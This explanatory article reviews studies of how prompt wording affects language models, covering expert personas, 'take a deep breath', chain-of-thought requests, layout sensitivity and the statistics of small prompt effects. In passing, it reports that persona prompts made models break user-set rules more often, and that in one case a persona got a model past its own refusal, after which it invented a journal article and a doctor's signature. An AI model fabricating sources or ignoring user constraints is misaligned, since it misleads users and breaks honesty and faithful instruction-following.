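In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answer 1,140 open-ended questions about medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Some prompts had a plain label, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist." Others had a fuller description of one of 38 specialists, and a search program and a language model chose the specialist to suit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded several qualities of each answer separately, from 1 to 5, without being told which prompt had produced it.

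| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Safety | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| Plain expert label | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Chosen specialist | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because the answers lost about as much clarity as they gained depth. The plain label is a better test of a role than the fuller descriptions, because Xiao and colleagues designed those to encourage professional terminology, so they partly asked for depth directly. The label alone raised depth by 0.19 and lowered clarity by 0.18, while accuracy stayed the same. This is very close to what the intentional stance predicts, at least for the one model that answered the questions.

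The chosen specialist role did slightly better than no role on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs. It did worse on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. The loss on explanations, 0.12, was about four times the gain on advice.

A good economist would explain inflation to a beginner in plain words, but the persona made the model write more like an economist addressing other economists. This suggests that the model was reproducing how experts tend to write rather than working out what an expert would say to this reader.

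### Real requests, with and without the role

Most of these experiments used questions written for a test, but Ji and colleagues started from real users' requests. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for messages in which the user assigned a role and then set a task. From each message they made two prompts with the same task, one with the role and one without, and discarded tasks that depended on the role. They then added one to three rules to each pair, using the same rules in both prompts, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a particular phrase.

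Eight models answered about 1,340 pairs of prompts each. Qwen3.5-397B, which was also one of the eight, played the user and continued most conversations to five turns. It served as the LLM judge as well. For each task, it wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions about each quality under test, such as expert depth. It wrote them from the prompt without the role, so both replies faced the same questions. The answers gave a score from 1 to 5:

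score = 1 + 4 × (questions passed / questions that applied)

An ordinary program checked whether the replies obeyed the added rules, so those results do not depend on the judge.

| Model | Depth, no role | Depth, with role | All rules obeyed, no role | All rules obeyed, with role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 | 3.55 | 77% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | 3.76 | 80% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 | 3.91 | 80% | 53% |
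| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 85% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 75% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89% | 59% |

Ji and colleagues report changes in depth as a percentage of the maximum score of 5, so the rise for Qwen3.5-4B is 20 points. On the checklist, the share of depth questions it passed rose from 39% to 64%. Six models gained significantly in depth. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not, and Sonnet's plans, code and documents became slightly less complete. Every model obeyed the rules less often when given a role, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

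In one pair, a user asked for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the reply described a standard prediction program. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the reply dealt with the shortage of septic patients in the data and warned that giving large amounts of fluid, the usual treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

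The warning about fluids comes from medicine, not data science. This knowledge was evidently already in the model, and the role seems to have prompted a more thorough answer in general. A model simply answering as a data scientist would have been less likely to discuss emergency medicine.

Another user asked for a short search pattern to find mentions of a 13th-month salary in German text, and the added rule forbade commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. When given the role of an analyst, it added an introduction and an explanation containing four commas, and noted that the pattern itself had none.

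Some of the gain in depth may come from requests that a model would otherwise have refused. In one case, a model declined to write a medical case study that had to refer to nonexistent images. When the prompt gave it the role of a medical researcher, it wrote the study, and its depth score rose from 1 to 5. It also invented a journal article and a hospital doctor's signature.

Such inventions were uncommon. Ji and colleagues examined the failures of Qwen3.5-397B in the persona condition and found unsupported details in 7.3% of its replies, most often statistics and the names of people or institutions. Personas had a small effect on such details, and the effect varied by model. GPT-5.4 gave slightly fewer of them when it was assigned a role.

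### Longer replies and the judge

Replies with a persona were longer, and a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a checklist. Ji and colleagues examined this in the four Qwen models, whose replies had grown the most. They first kept only the pairs in which the reply with a role was between 0.8 and 1.2 times as long as the reply without one. This reduced the average gain in depth from 0.97 to 0.46. They also fitted a regression that allowed for length, which has roughly this form:

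change in depth = a + b × log(length with role / length without role)

If both replies have the same length, the logarithm is 0, so *a* is the gain that length does not account for. The estimate of *a* is 0.36. By these two methods, length accounts for between half and almost two-thirds of the improvement.

Neither method gives the true size of the effect. The warning about brain injuries made the reply both longer and better, so adjusting for length removes some of the improvement. Pairs of similar length may also be unusual, because the persona did not have its normal effect on length in those cases.

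The small average increase in unsupported details disappeared when Ji and colleagues adjusted for length. Length explained almost none of the increase in broken rules. A persona cut the odds of obeying a rule to about one-eighth, multiplying them by 0.124 before the adjustment and by 0.127 after it.

The depth scores also depend on the judge. Three people graded 100 of the pairs with the same checklists, without knowing which replies came from a persona. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60, 0.69 and 0.70 between each person and the judge, and 0.62 among the three people. So the judge applied the checklists about as people do. But a high score may not mean real expertise, because people can also mistake technical vocabulary for depth.

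Ji and colleagues then had other models grade 200 pairs of replies by Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows the change each judge attributed to the persona.

| Judge | Depth | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.49 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.63 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | +0.60 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | +0.52 | −0.15 |

All four judges rated the replies with a persona as more complete, but they disagreed about how much deeper those replies were and whether they were more or less correct. The original judge's figure for depth was also far lower on these 200 pairs than its 0.96 for the same model over the whole experiment. The pairs are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

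### What the prediction leaves unexplained

The intentional stance correctly predicts that an expert persona will add depth without improving recall, but so does learned association, since experts write in more detail than other people do. Comparing the persona with a direct request could help separate the two explanations. If a helpful assistant takes "You are a cardiologist" as a hint about the answer the user wants, it should respond at least as strongly to "Answer in the detail a cardiologist would expect." If only the persona adds depth, that would favour learned association or the role-play account, which attributes beliefs and desires to the character the model portrays.

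The broken rules are harder to reconcile with the prediction, because a competent analyst who is told to avoid commas would avoid them. One can explain the results by saying that the model wanted to sound like an analyst more than it wanted to obey the user, but nobody had a reason to assume this before seeing them.

Llama 3.3 70B had the largest drop in rule-following, 30 points, with no significant gain in depth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped 17 points and gained no depth either. These results are evidence against the idea that models break rules, such as a ban on commas, because they are giving deeper answers.

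The role may have done harm simply because it added one more sentence for the model to take into account. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' results with names and colours make this plausible. Repeating Ji and colleagues' comparison with a favourite colour in place of the profession would test this. If the models broke the rules as often as they did with the profession, the expertise would not be the cause.

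Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth when given an expert role. A ceiling effect does not explain this, because without a role it scored 3.26, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, which both improved. Its post-training may have taught it to judge the right level of detail from the task and give little weight to an assigned profession. This is an explanation from the design stance. A direct request for more depth would test it, since a model trained this way should still respond to the request.

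## Why did "take a deep breath" raise scores, and does it still?

In 2023, one of Google's language models solved 34% of a set of school arithmetic problems with no phrase added to its prompt, and 80% when its answers began with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Most of the improvement came from getting the model to write out its working, and several phrases that don't mention breathing did this almost as well. Newer models usually write out their working anyway, so the phrase probably doesn't help them much.

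### How the loop found the phrase

Yang and colleagues used two versions of the same model. PaLM 2-L, which had only had pre-training, solved the problems. A second version, which had also had post-training, proposed the wording. The loop worked like this:

1. It began with the instruction "Let's solve the problem", with which PaLM 2-L got 60.5% of about 260 practice problems right.
2. A program wrote a prompt for the proposing model. The prompt listed the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, worst first, and showed three practice problems with a marker where the new instruction would go.
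3. The proposing model answered this prompt eight times at a temperature of 1, which produced up to eight different instructions.
4. The program placed each new instruction at the start of the answer to every practice problem, and PaLM 2-L continued the text from there.
5. The program added the new instructions and their scores to the list and went back to step 2.

A run normally lasted 200 rounds, so it could try up to 1,600 instructions. Scores rose quickly at first. "Let's break it down!" reached 71.3% in round 4, and "Let's do the math!" reached 78.2% in round 6. The deep breath phrase appeared in round 107 and scored 80.2%. The search depended on feedback from earlier rounds. When Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once and showed the proposing model only the starting instruction and its score, none of the 50 beat "Let's solve the problem."

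They then tested the instructions on 1,319 new problems. These are some of PaLM 2-L's scores:

| First words of the answer | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure…" | 58.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's solve the problem." | 60.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
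| "Let's do the math!" | 76.3% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

The last two rows differ by four problems out of 1,319, well within the sampling error of about one percentage point. "Break this down." doesn't mention breathing or calm, so the first half of the winning phrase was not necessary to reach this score.

Yang and colleagues reported the instruction with the highest test score from each run, so luck probably inflated the winning scores slightly. But the deep breath phrase also beat "Let's think step by step" by more than nine points on each of two other sets of mathematics problems, so its advantage over that phrase seems real for this model.

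The advantage may not extend to other models. Yang and colleagues also ran the loop with text-bison, a Google model that had already been through post-training, and different phrases scored highest. The model got 68.5% with the best phrase, "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", placed after the question, 64.4% with "Let's think step by step", and 56.8% with no phrase. The wording therefore made far less difference to text-bison than to PaLM 2-L.

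### A beautiful day and a good restaurant

The 2022 experiment by Kojima and colleagues helps separate the effect of an instruction to reason from the effect of adding words. They tried 16 phrases at the start of the answer on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, using a version of GPT-3 that is now very old.

| Phrase | Type | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Encourages reasoning | 78.7% |
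| "First," | Encourages reasoning | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | Encourages reasoning | 74.5% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | Encourages reasoning | 70.3% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | Encourages reasoning | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | Misleading | 18.7% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading | 9.3% |
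| No phrase | | 17.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | Irrelevant | 15.5% |
| "It's a beautiful day." | Irrelevant | 13.1% |

All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning raised the score by at least 28 points, and none of the other seven raised it by more than about one. Extra words alone therefore didn't help. Neither did the pleasant remark "It's a beautiful day", though it might well relax a nervous student.

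"First," did almost as well as the full sentence, though it is barely an instruction. A writer who begins an answer with "First," has to follow it with a first step, and a program that predicts text will do the same.

The result of asking for an incorrect answer is harder to interpret. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have got every problem wrong, and one that responded only to the words "step by step" should have scored close to 79%. The score was about the same as with no phrase, so asking for an incorrect answer clearly affected the output, but the model didn't fully follow the instruction.

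The benefit also depended on the task. "Let's think step by step" raised the score from 0.2% to 57.6% on joining the last letters of four names, which requires finding each letter and keeping them in order. On two sets of easy arithmetic problems, one score rose by 3.4 points and the other fell by 2.6. On common-sense questions, such as where to find a well-used toy car, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. If the phrase worked by making the model more careful or more motivated, it should have helped on these questions too, since the model got almost a third of them wrong without the phrase.

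### Why writing the steps helps

Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each, sells 36 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill?

A language model produces each token with one pass through its network, and each pass performs a limited series of calculations. If the model has to answer immediately, it must multiply, subtract and divide before it writes anything. If it writes "6 × 14 = 84" first, it can use the 84 to predict the next tokens, so it only has to subtract 36 from 84 and then divide 48 by 4. Writing out the steps gives the model dozens of passes instead of one or two, and the text stores the intermediate results. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) similarly describes a chain of thought as using computation to split a task into smaller, simpler ones.

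Kojima and colleagues made this use of the text explicit in their second prompt, which extracted the final answer. It repeated the question and the model's reasoning, then ended with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

Steps help only if the model can do each of them reliably. If it gets each step right with probability q, and one mistake spoils the answer, it gets a problem with k steps right with probability

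q × q × … × q = qᵏ.

With three steps and q = 0.92, that is 78%. With q = 0.5, it is 12.5%, which may be no better than guessing. This would explain why Kojima and colleagues found that the phrase did little for small models. Unnecessary steps can also do harm, since each is another chance to make a mistake. The GPT-3 model sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one.

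The "take a deep breath" sentence helped PaLM 2-L because text that announces step-by-step work usually continues with the steps, and the steps made the sum easier to compute. This explanation doesn't require the model to be calmer.

### Positive thinking

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) came close to testing "take a deep breath" separately from the instruction to reason. It tested encouraging phrases on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old models. Combining openings such as "You are highly intelligent." with a task description and a closing phrase gave 60 system prompts, including an empty one. The models attempted up to 100 school arithmetic problems with each prompt, once with a template that made them reason step by step and once without.

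With no system prompt, the step-by-step template raised scores on 100 problems from 9% to 35% for Mistral 7B, from 7% to 47% for Llama 2 13B and from 18% to 63% for Llama 2 70B.

The closing phrases made almost none. Battle and Gollapudi published the score for every prompt, so it is possible to average the 15 prompts that share each closing phrase. These averages are for the step-by-step template:

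| Closing phrase | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 45.5% | 66.5% |
| "Take a deep breath and think carefully." | 40.5% | 45.9% | 65.8% |
| "This will be fun!" | 40.6% | 45.5% | 65.3% |
| "I really need your help!" | 39.7% | 44.7% | 67.1% |

The deep breath prompt changed the average by less than one problem in 100 for all three models. Its wording differs from Yang and colleagues' phrase, and a test with only 100 problems could miss a small effect. But an effect as large as the eight-point gap between their phrase and "Let's think step by step" on PaLM 2-L would have been obvious.

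Battle and Gollapudi were more impressed by positive thinking than these averages suggest. They compared each prompt with the empty one. With Mistral 7B, the empty prompt happened to produce the lowest of the 60 scores, so every phrase matched or beat it, including the plain "Answer the following math question." With Llama 2 13B, the empty prompt scored above the average of all 60.

### The Star Trek prompt

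They also had each model improve its own prompt with DSPy, a program that automates this kind of search. On 50 problems, Llama 2 70B produced a system prompt with the instruction to "plot a course through this turbulence and locate the source of the anomaly". The answer was to begin "Captain's Log, Stardate [insert date here]". Battle and Gollapudi concluded that expressing an affinity for *Star Trek* could apparently improve the model's mathematical reasoning.

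Their own scores give little support to this. With the *Star Trek* prompt, the model got 66% on the 50 problems used to choose the prompt but only 52% on 50 others. On the second set, it got 60% with no system prompt and 68% with the best positive-thinking prompt. The gap between 52% and 60% is only four problems and may be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that the *Star Trek* prompt helped.

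The same pattern appeared with 100 problems. The optimised prompts did much better than the best hand-written ones on the problems used for the search, and slightly or clearly worse on the others:

| Model | Search problems: hand-written | Search problems: optimised | Other problems: hand-written | Other problems: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25% | 40% | 47% | 46% |
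| Llama 2 70B | 39% | 61% | 70% | 60% |

Battle and Gollapudi recommend automatic optimisation because the optimised prompts had a higher average over both sets and more even scores. But the comparison isn't quite fair on either side, because the search had already used the first set, and the researchers picked the best of 60 hand-written prompts after scoring them.

Some of the other optimised prompts are more revealing than the *Star Trek* one. Mistral 7B's prompt for 100 problems was an instruction to output "even" if the sum of two numbers was even and "odd" otherwise. Following it would have made every answer wrong, yet Mistral 7B got 39% of the new problems right, compared with 35% without a system prompt. Llama 2 13B's prompt was an instruction to solve 2x + 3 = 7, and the model still got 46% of the actual problems right. The models must have largely ignored these instructions and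 relied on the question and the four solved examples in every prompt.

The prompt that Llama 2 70B wrote for 100 problems was an emotional appeal, in which the life of a president's adviser depended on the answer. The model got 60% of the new problems right with this prompt and 63% with no added prompt.

*Revisiting OPRO* (2024) repeated Yang and colleagues' loop with other models to find a winning phrase for each. For the smallest Llama 2, that phrase was "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection with arithmetic. With it, the model answered 29.8% of questions correctly, against 24.3% with "Let's think step by step". The same phrase won the search on Llama 2 70B but scored only 28.0% in the final test, while "Let's think step by step" scored 39.4%.

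### Models that already reason

Developers soon turned the advice into a training method. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* traces the idea to Galactica, a 2022 scientific language model with a marked section for step-by-step work. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning, which makes successful behaviour more likely, to train o1 to write a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek did the same with R1, a model that anyone can download. Qwen3 has a switch that turns the reasoning on or off, as *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) describes. Some models without this training also write a chain of thought. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, does so.

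Such a model already thinks step by step without being asked. Two months before its report on tips and threats, the Wharton group measured what asking still adds. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times under each condition. One prompt ended with "Think step by step." Another told the model to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking", and a third let it answer however it liked.

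Among the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps instead of a direct answer improved average accuracy by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, was not statistically significant. However, the direct-answer prompt forbade thinking, and few users would write such a prompt. Many of the models reasoned in steps anyway when they were free to answer as they liked. This fits the replication by Vaugrante and colleagues, in which the phrase brought no average gain.

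Asking for steps also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%. Average accuracy can rise while this share falls, because a small risk of error adds up over many attempts. If a model's accuracy on an easy question drops from 100% to 95%, its chance of being right 25 times in a row drops to 0.95²⁵, or 28%.

The three reasoning models, all from 2025, gained little or nothing. Average accuracy rose by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini and fell by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while replies took 20% to 80% longer. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) cites a worse result, in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on tasks from cognitive psychology.

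More reasoning isn't always useful to a model that already reasons at length. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B kept writing many more tokens even when its first reasoning step already led to the right answer. Yet the paper's test prompt for DeepSeek-R1 still began with "Please reason step by step".

A request for effort may still matter where a model sets its own thinking time. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, whose current text covers GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, recommends telling such models to "think hard" and reports more consistent results from doing so. In its example, ChatGPT-5 was asked to count the references in a document and gave a wrong answer, 77, in less than five seconds. In a new conversation, it gave the right number after about 400 seconds. But ChatGPT-5 set that longer time itself, so the example is better evidence for longer thinking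 than for the phrase.

There seems to be no published test of "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" on the reasoning models of 2026. The best guess is that "take a deep breath" does nothing and that asking for step-by-step work is redundant, because these models are already trained to do that.

### What the words predict

On PaLM 2-L, the deep breath phrase raised the score by 46 points, and "Let's think step by step" alone raised it by 38. Anyone who reads the second phrase as a request, or as announcing a method, would expect the model to write out steps and solve more problems that need them. All four hypotheses about the model predicted this gain. The model followed an instruction, at least in the sense that its output matched what the words described, although it had not been trained to follow instructions.

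Neither the breath nor any calming effect can explain the remaining eight points, because "Break this down." did equally well. No one would have predicted from the meaning of the prompts that "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" would score 22 points lower than "Let's think step by step". The word "together" doesn't explain that gap, since adding it to "Let's solve the problem" lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

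Some effects of a prompt can be predicted from how the model works but not from what the prompt says. A model usually processes text from left to right, so it reads the start of a prompt before the information that comes later. Repeating the prompt adds no new information, reward or encouragement, but it lets the model process the second copy after reading the whole request. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with their reasoning turned off. Repetition clearly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and task and clearly reduced it in none. On one task, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

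## Why does the same phrase help one model or task and not another?

Changing only the layout of a prompt can move a model's score by several points, more than most popular tips do. A phrase that seems to help one model and hurt another may therefore matter no more than a new layout. Much of the remaining inconsistency comes from how researchers choose phrases and score answers, and from post-training, which can make a phrase that helped one model hurt its successor.

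### Changing only the layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed the layout of prompts but not their meaning. In a prompt with parts labelled "Passage:" and "Answer:", for example, they varied the capitals in the labels, the punctuation after them or the spacing between the parts. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks with versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, both now very old.

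The median gap between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. On a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points for every version of Llama 2. Larger models, worked examples and post-training did not remove the sensitivity.

The gap between the best and worst of ten layouts is larger than the difference a user would typically see. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten are about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. A gap of 7.5 points then implies a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two layouts picked at random would differ by almost 3 points on average.

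Li and colleagues' emotional phrases raised scores by just under one point on average. A typical change in prompt layout would shift the score on a single task by more than that. Their average is more reliable than a single-task result because it covers dozens of tasks, over which the effects of layout partly cancel out. But a gain of two or three points from offering a tip on one task is very weak evidence that the tip helped.

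A prompt layout that suits one model often doesn't suit another, and people wouldn't normally explain this by saying that a model likes certain punctuation. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points, switching to another layout put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

### Sensitivity in newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points each model lost with the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks. "Added context" includes personas and emotional phrases.

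| Model | Typos and other word changes | Added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

For every model except GPT-5, the worst addition of meaningless characters did more harm than the worst persona, emotional phrase or other added context. GPT-5 was much more sensitive to added words than to added characters, though it might be steadier with its normal amount of reasoning. Each figure reflects the worst change of its kind and only one run of each prompt, so chance accounts for some of the losses.

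Letting a model reason does not necessarily solve the problem. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 with three kinds of word change, chain-of-thought reasoning made the answers more accurate overall, but the average loss caused by the changes fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from wording. Let p be the share of wordings with which a model gets a particular question right, and P its accuracy over all questions and wordings. The share of variation due to wording is then

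average of p(1 − p) / P(1 − P).

If a model always gets the same half of the questions right, p is 1 or 0 for every question, and the share is zero. If it guesses every time, the share is close to 100%. The share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Wording accounted for over half of the variation on MMLU and GPQA, two of the benchmarks that researchers have used most to test tips, personas and politeness. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have about the same knowledge of the material in these tests, so they differ mainly in how sensitive they are to wording. For GPQA, guessing seems a more likely explanation, at least when models have little room to reason, because even a meaningless change in wording can alter a guess.

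### Right 51 times or 100 times

The result of a test also depends on how often a model must answer a question correctly to pass it. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times. They used three separate thresholds for passing a question, which required the model to get it right at least 51 times, at least 90 times or all 100 times. The table shows the share of questions passed with and without an instruction to begin the answer with "The correct answer is".

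| Standard | GPT-4o, with instruction | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o mini, with instruction | GPT-4o mini, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 51 right | 47% | 46% | 39% | 42% |
| At least 90 right | 36% | 30% | 33% | 23% |
| All 100 right | 30% | 22% | 30% | 17% |

The instruction clearly helped both models by the strictest standard but made no significant difference to either by the majority standard. Both results are correct, because a small change in reliability can greatly affect the chance of a perfect record without changing whether most answers are right. The instruction may also have prevented occasional oddly worded replies that a scoring program would misread.

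Meincke and colleagues conclude that neither model significantly outperformed guessing at the strictest standard, because they compare the scores with 25%. That comparison is misleading because a guesser would pass almost no questions at that standard. The chance of guessing right 100 times in a row is 0.25¹⁰⁰.

The study also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". Across two models and three standards, only one of the six comparisons was significant, with "Please" scoring about six points higher on GPT-4o mini by the majority standard. A researcher who reported only that comparison could have claimed that politeness works.

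### Large swings on single questions

These averages are small, but the effects on individual questions can be very large. For GPT-4o, "Please" raised the success rate on one question by 61 points and lowered it on another by 63. With 100 trials per prompt and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points, so both changes are around nine standard errors. If the trials were independent, chance would almost never produce changes that large, even among 198 questions.

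A phrase can cause a real swing of this size even if it changes token scores only slightly. Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in this test, so that the program would pick the highest-scoring token at every step. Suppose the right token scores 0.1 higher than a wrong one after "Please" and 0.1 lower after "I order". Switching from "Please" to "I order" would lower the right token's probability from 52.5% to 47.5% at a temperature of 1, but from 100% to 0% at a temperature of 0. In practice, answers vary somewhat even at 0, probably because tiny rounding differences in the hardware change which token scores highest when the scores are nearly tied.

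The later Wharton test of tips and threats used a temperature of 1 and asked each question only 25 times per prompt, which leaves much more room for chance. If the probability of a right answer is p under both prompts, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2p(1 − p) / 25).

For p = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 14 points. Suppose a model gets a question right 8 times out of 25 without a tip and 17 times with one. The difference is 36 points, or about 2.5 standard errors, which would look impressive if the experiment had only one question. But 198 questions, eight variants and five models make 7,920 comparisons. If p were 0.5 in all of them and none of the phrases had any effect, chance would still produce a difference of at least 36 points in either direction about 1.5% of the time, or in about 120 comparisons.

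The true number must be lower, because chance has less effect on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong.

| Probability of a right answer | Standard error of the difference | A 36-point swing in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.1 points | 2.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 points | 2.9 |
| 90% | 8.5 points | 4.2 |
| 99% | 2.8 points | 12.8 |

In the March test, GPT-4o answered 30% of the questions correctly in all 100 trials with the formatting instruction, and such questions add almost nothing to the number of swings expected by chance. The remaining chance swings would also tend to cluster, because all eight variants are compared with the same baseline.

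To separate real swings from chance, an experimenter could take the questions with the largest swings and ask each again, say 100 times with the phrase and 100 times without, alternating. Swings due to chance would average close to zero in the new data. Real ones would mostly remain, though somewhat smaller, because they were selected partly by luck. The experimenter could then repeat the test with paraphrases to see whether the phrase's meaning matters.

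### Picking the winner

Researchers and users usually hear about the phrases that did best. The best of 11 useless phrases, the same number as the emotional phrases, will score on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the true value. The best of 100 will score about 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Online advice is selected in a similar way, since people who see no improvement from a tip have little reason to post about it.

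Testing the best-scoring phrase on new questions removes any advantage it had by luck on the original ones, but the phrase may still suit only one model, as the best prompt layouts in Sclar and colleagues' study often did. To show that a phrase motivates language models in general, researchers need to test it on models and tasks that weren't used to choose it.

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, the search for the best prompt for a given model and task, from prompt science, the study of prompts through claims that an experiment could refute. A company that only wants its chatbot to work can reasonably use whichever prompt performs best, but finding that prompt isn't enough to show whether the chatbot responds to offers of money.

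### Advice that stops working

Some apparent inconsistencies arise only because one study rewards longer replies and another counts right answers. Others come from differences in training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions still do worse when an instruction is worded in a valid way that did not appear in their training. Developers train their models on different examples, so we should expect the same sentence to work better with some models than with others.

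Developers' prompting guides show how quickly useful wording changes from one model to the next. In 2025, Anthropic recommended the words "Don't hold back. Give it your all." to get more elaborate web pages from Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which now covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, no longer includes that phrase, though it still suggests asking the model to "go beyond the basics". It also advises developers using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to soften aggressive wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when…" to "Use this tool when…", because these models respond more strongly to the system prompt and might otherwise use the tool too often.

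OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* describes a similar problem at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's prompt told the model to "Be THOROUGH" and get "the FULL picture" before replying. This had worked with older models, but on small tasks it often made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it didn't need. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* accordingly tells developers to "avoid overly firm language".

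OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* describes all-caps text and "incentives like bribes or tips" as generally unnecessary and suggests trying them only if a prompt needs them. It also warns that if old prompts contain them, GPT-4.1 may follow those prompts "too strictly".

The guides don't report controlled experiments on these phrases, so they are weaker evidence than the benchmark studies. But they describe specific failures, and some of their advice contradicts what worked with earlier models. They also suggest that an emphatic instruction to search can help a model that searches too little but cause excessive searching in one that already searches enough.

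A helpful assistant might make this mistake if it thought the capital letters meant the user wanted an exhaustive search. A learned association between emphatic wording and thorough work would also explain the mistake. An agent that wanted a reward for a good result would have less reason to keep searching once it had what it needed.

Some phrases no longer help with the newest models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 already checks its work well and that telling it to do so can make it check too much. At medium effort or above, Claude Fable 5.2 kept thinking even when told to answer without deliberating, so Anthropic's guide recommends lowering the effort setting instead. We may learn little about models like these from results on older ones, where the prompt was often the only way to influence the amount of reasoning.

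Older test methods may not work for newer models either. Google Cloud recommends leaving Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may make it repeat itself or perform worse. A researcher who set the temperature to 0, as many earlier studies did, could get a low score because of the temperature rather than the phrase.

Two studies of "GPT-4o" may have tested different versions of the model. The March Wharton test used a version from August 2024. If two such studies find different effects of rudeness, the cause could be the version, the questions, the layout or chance.

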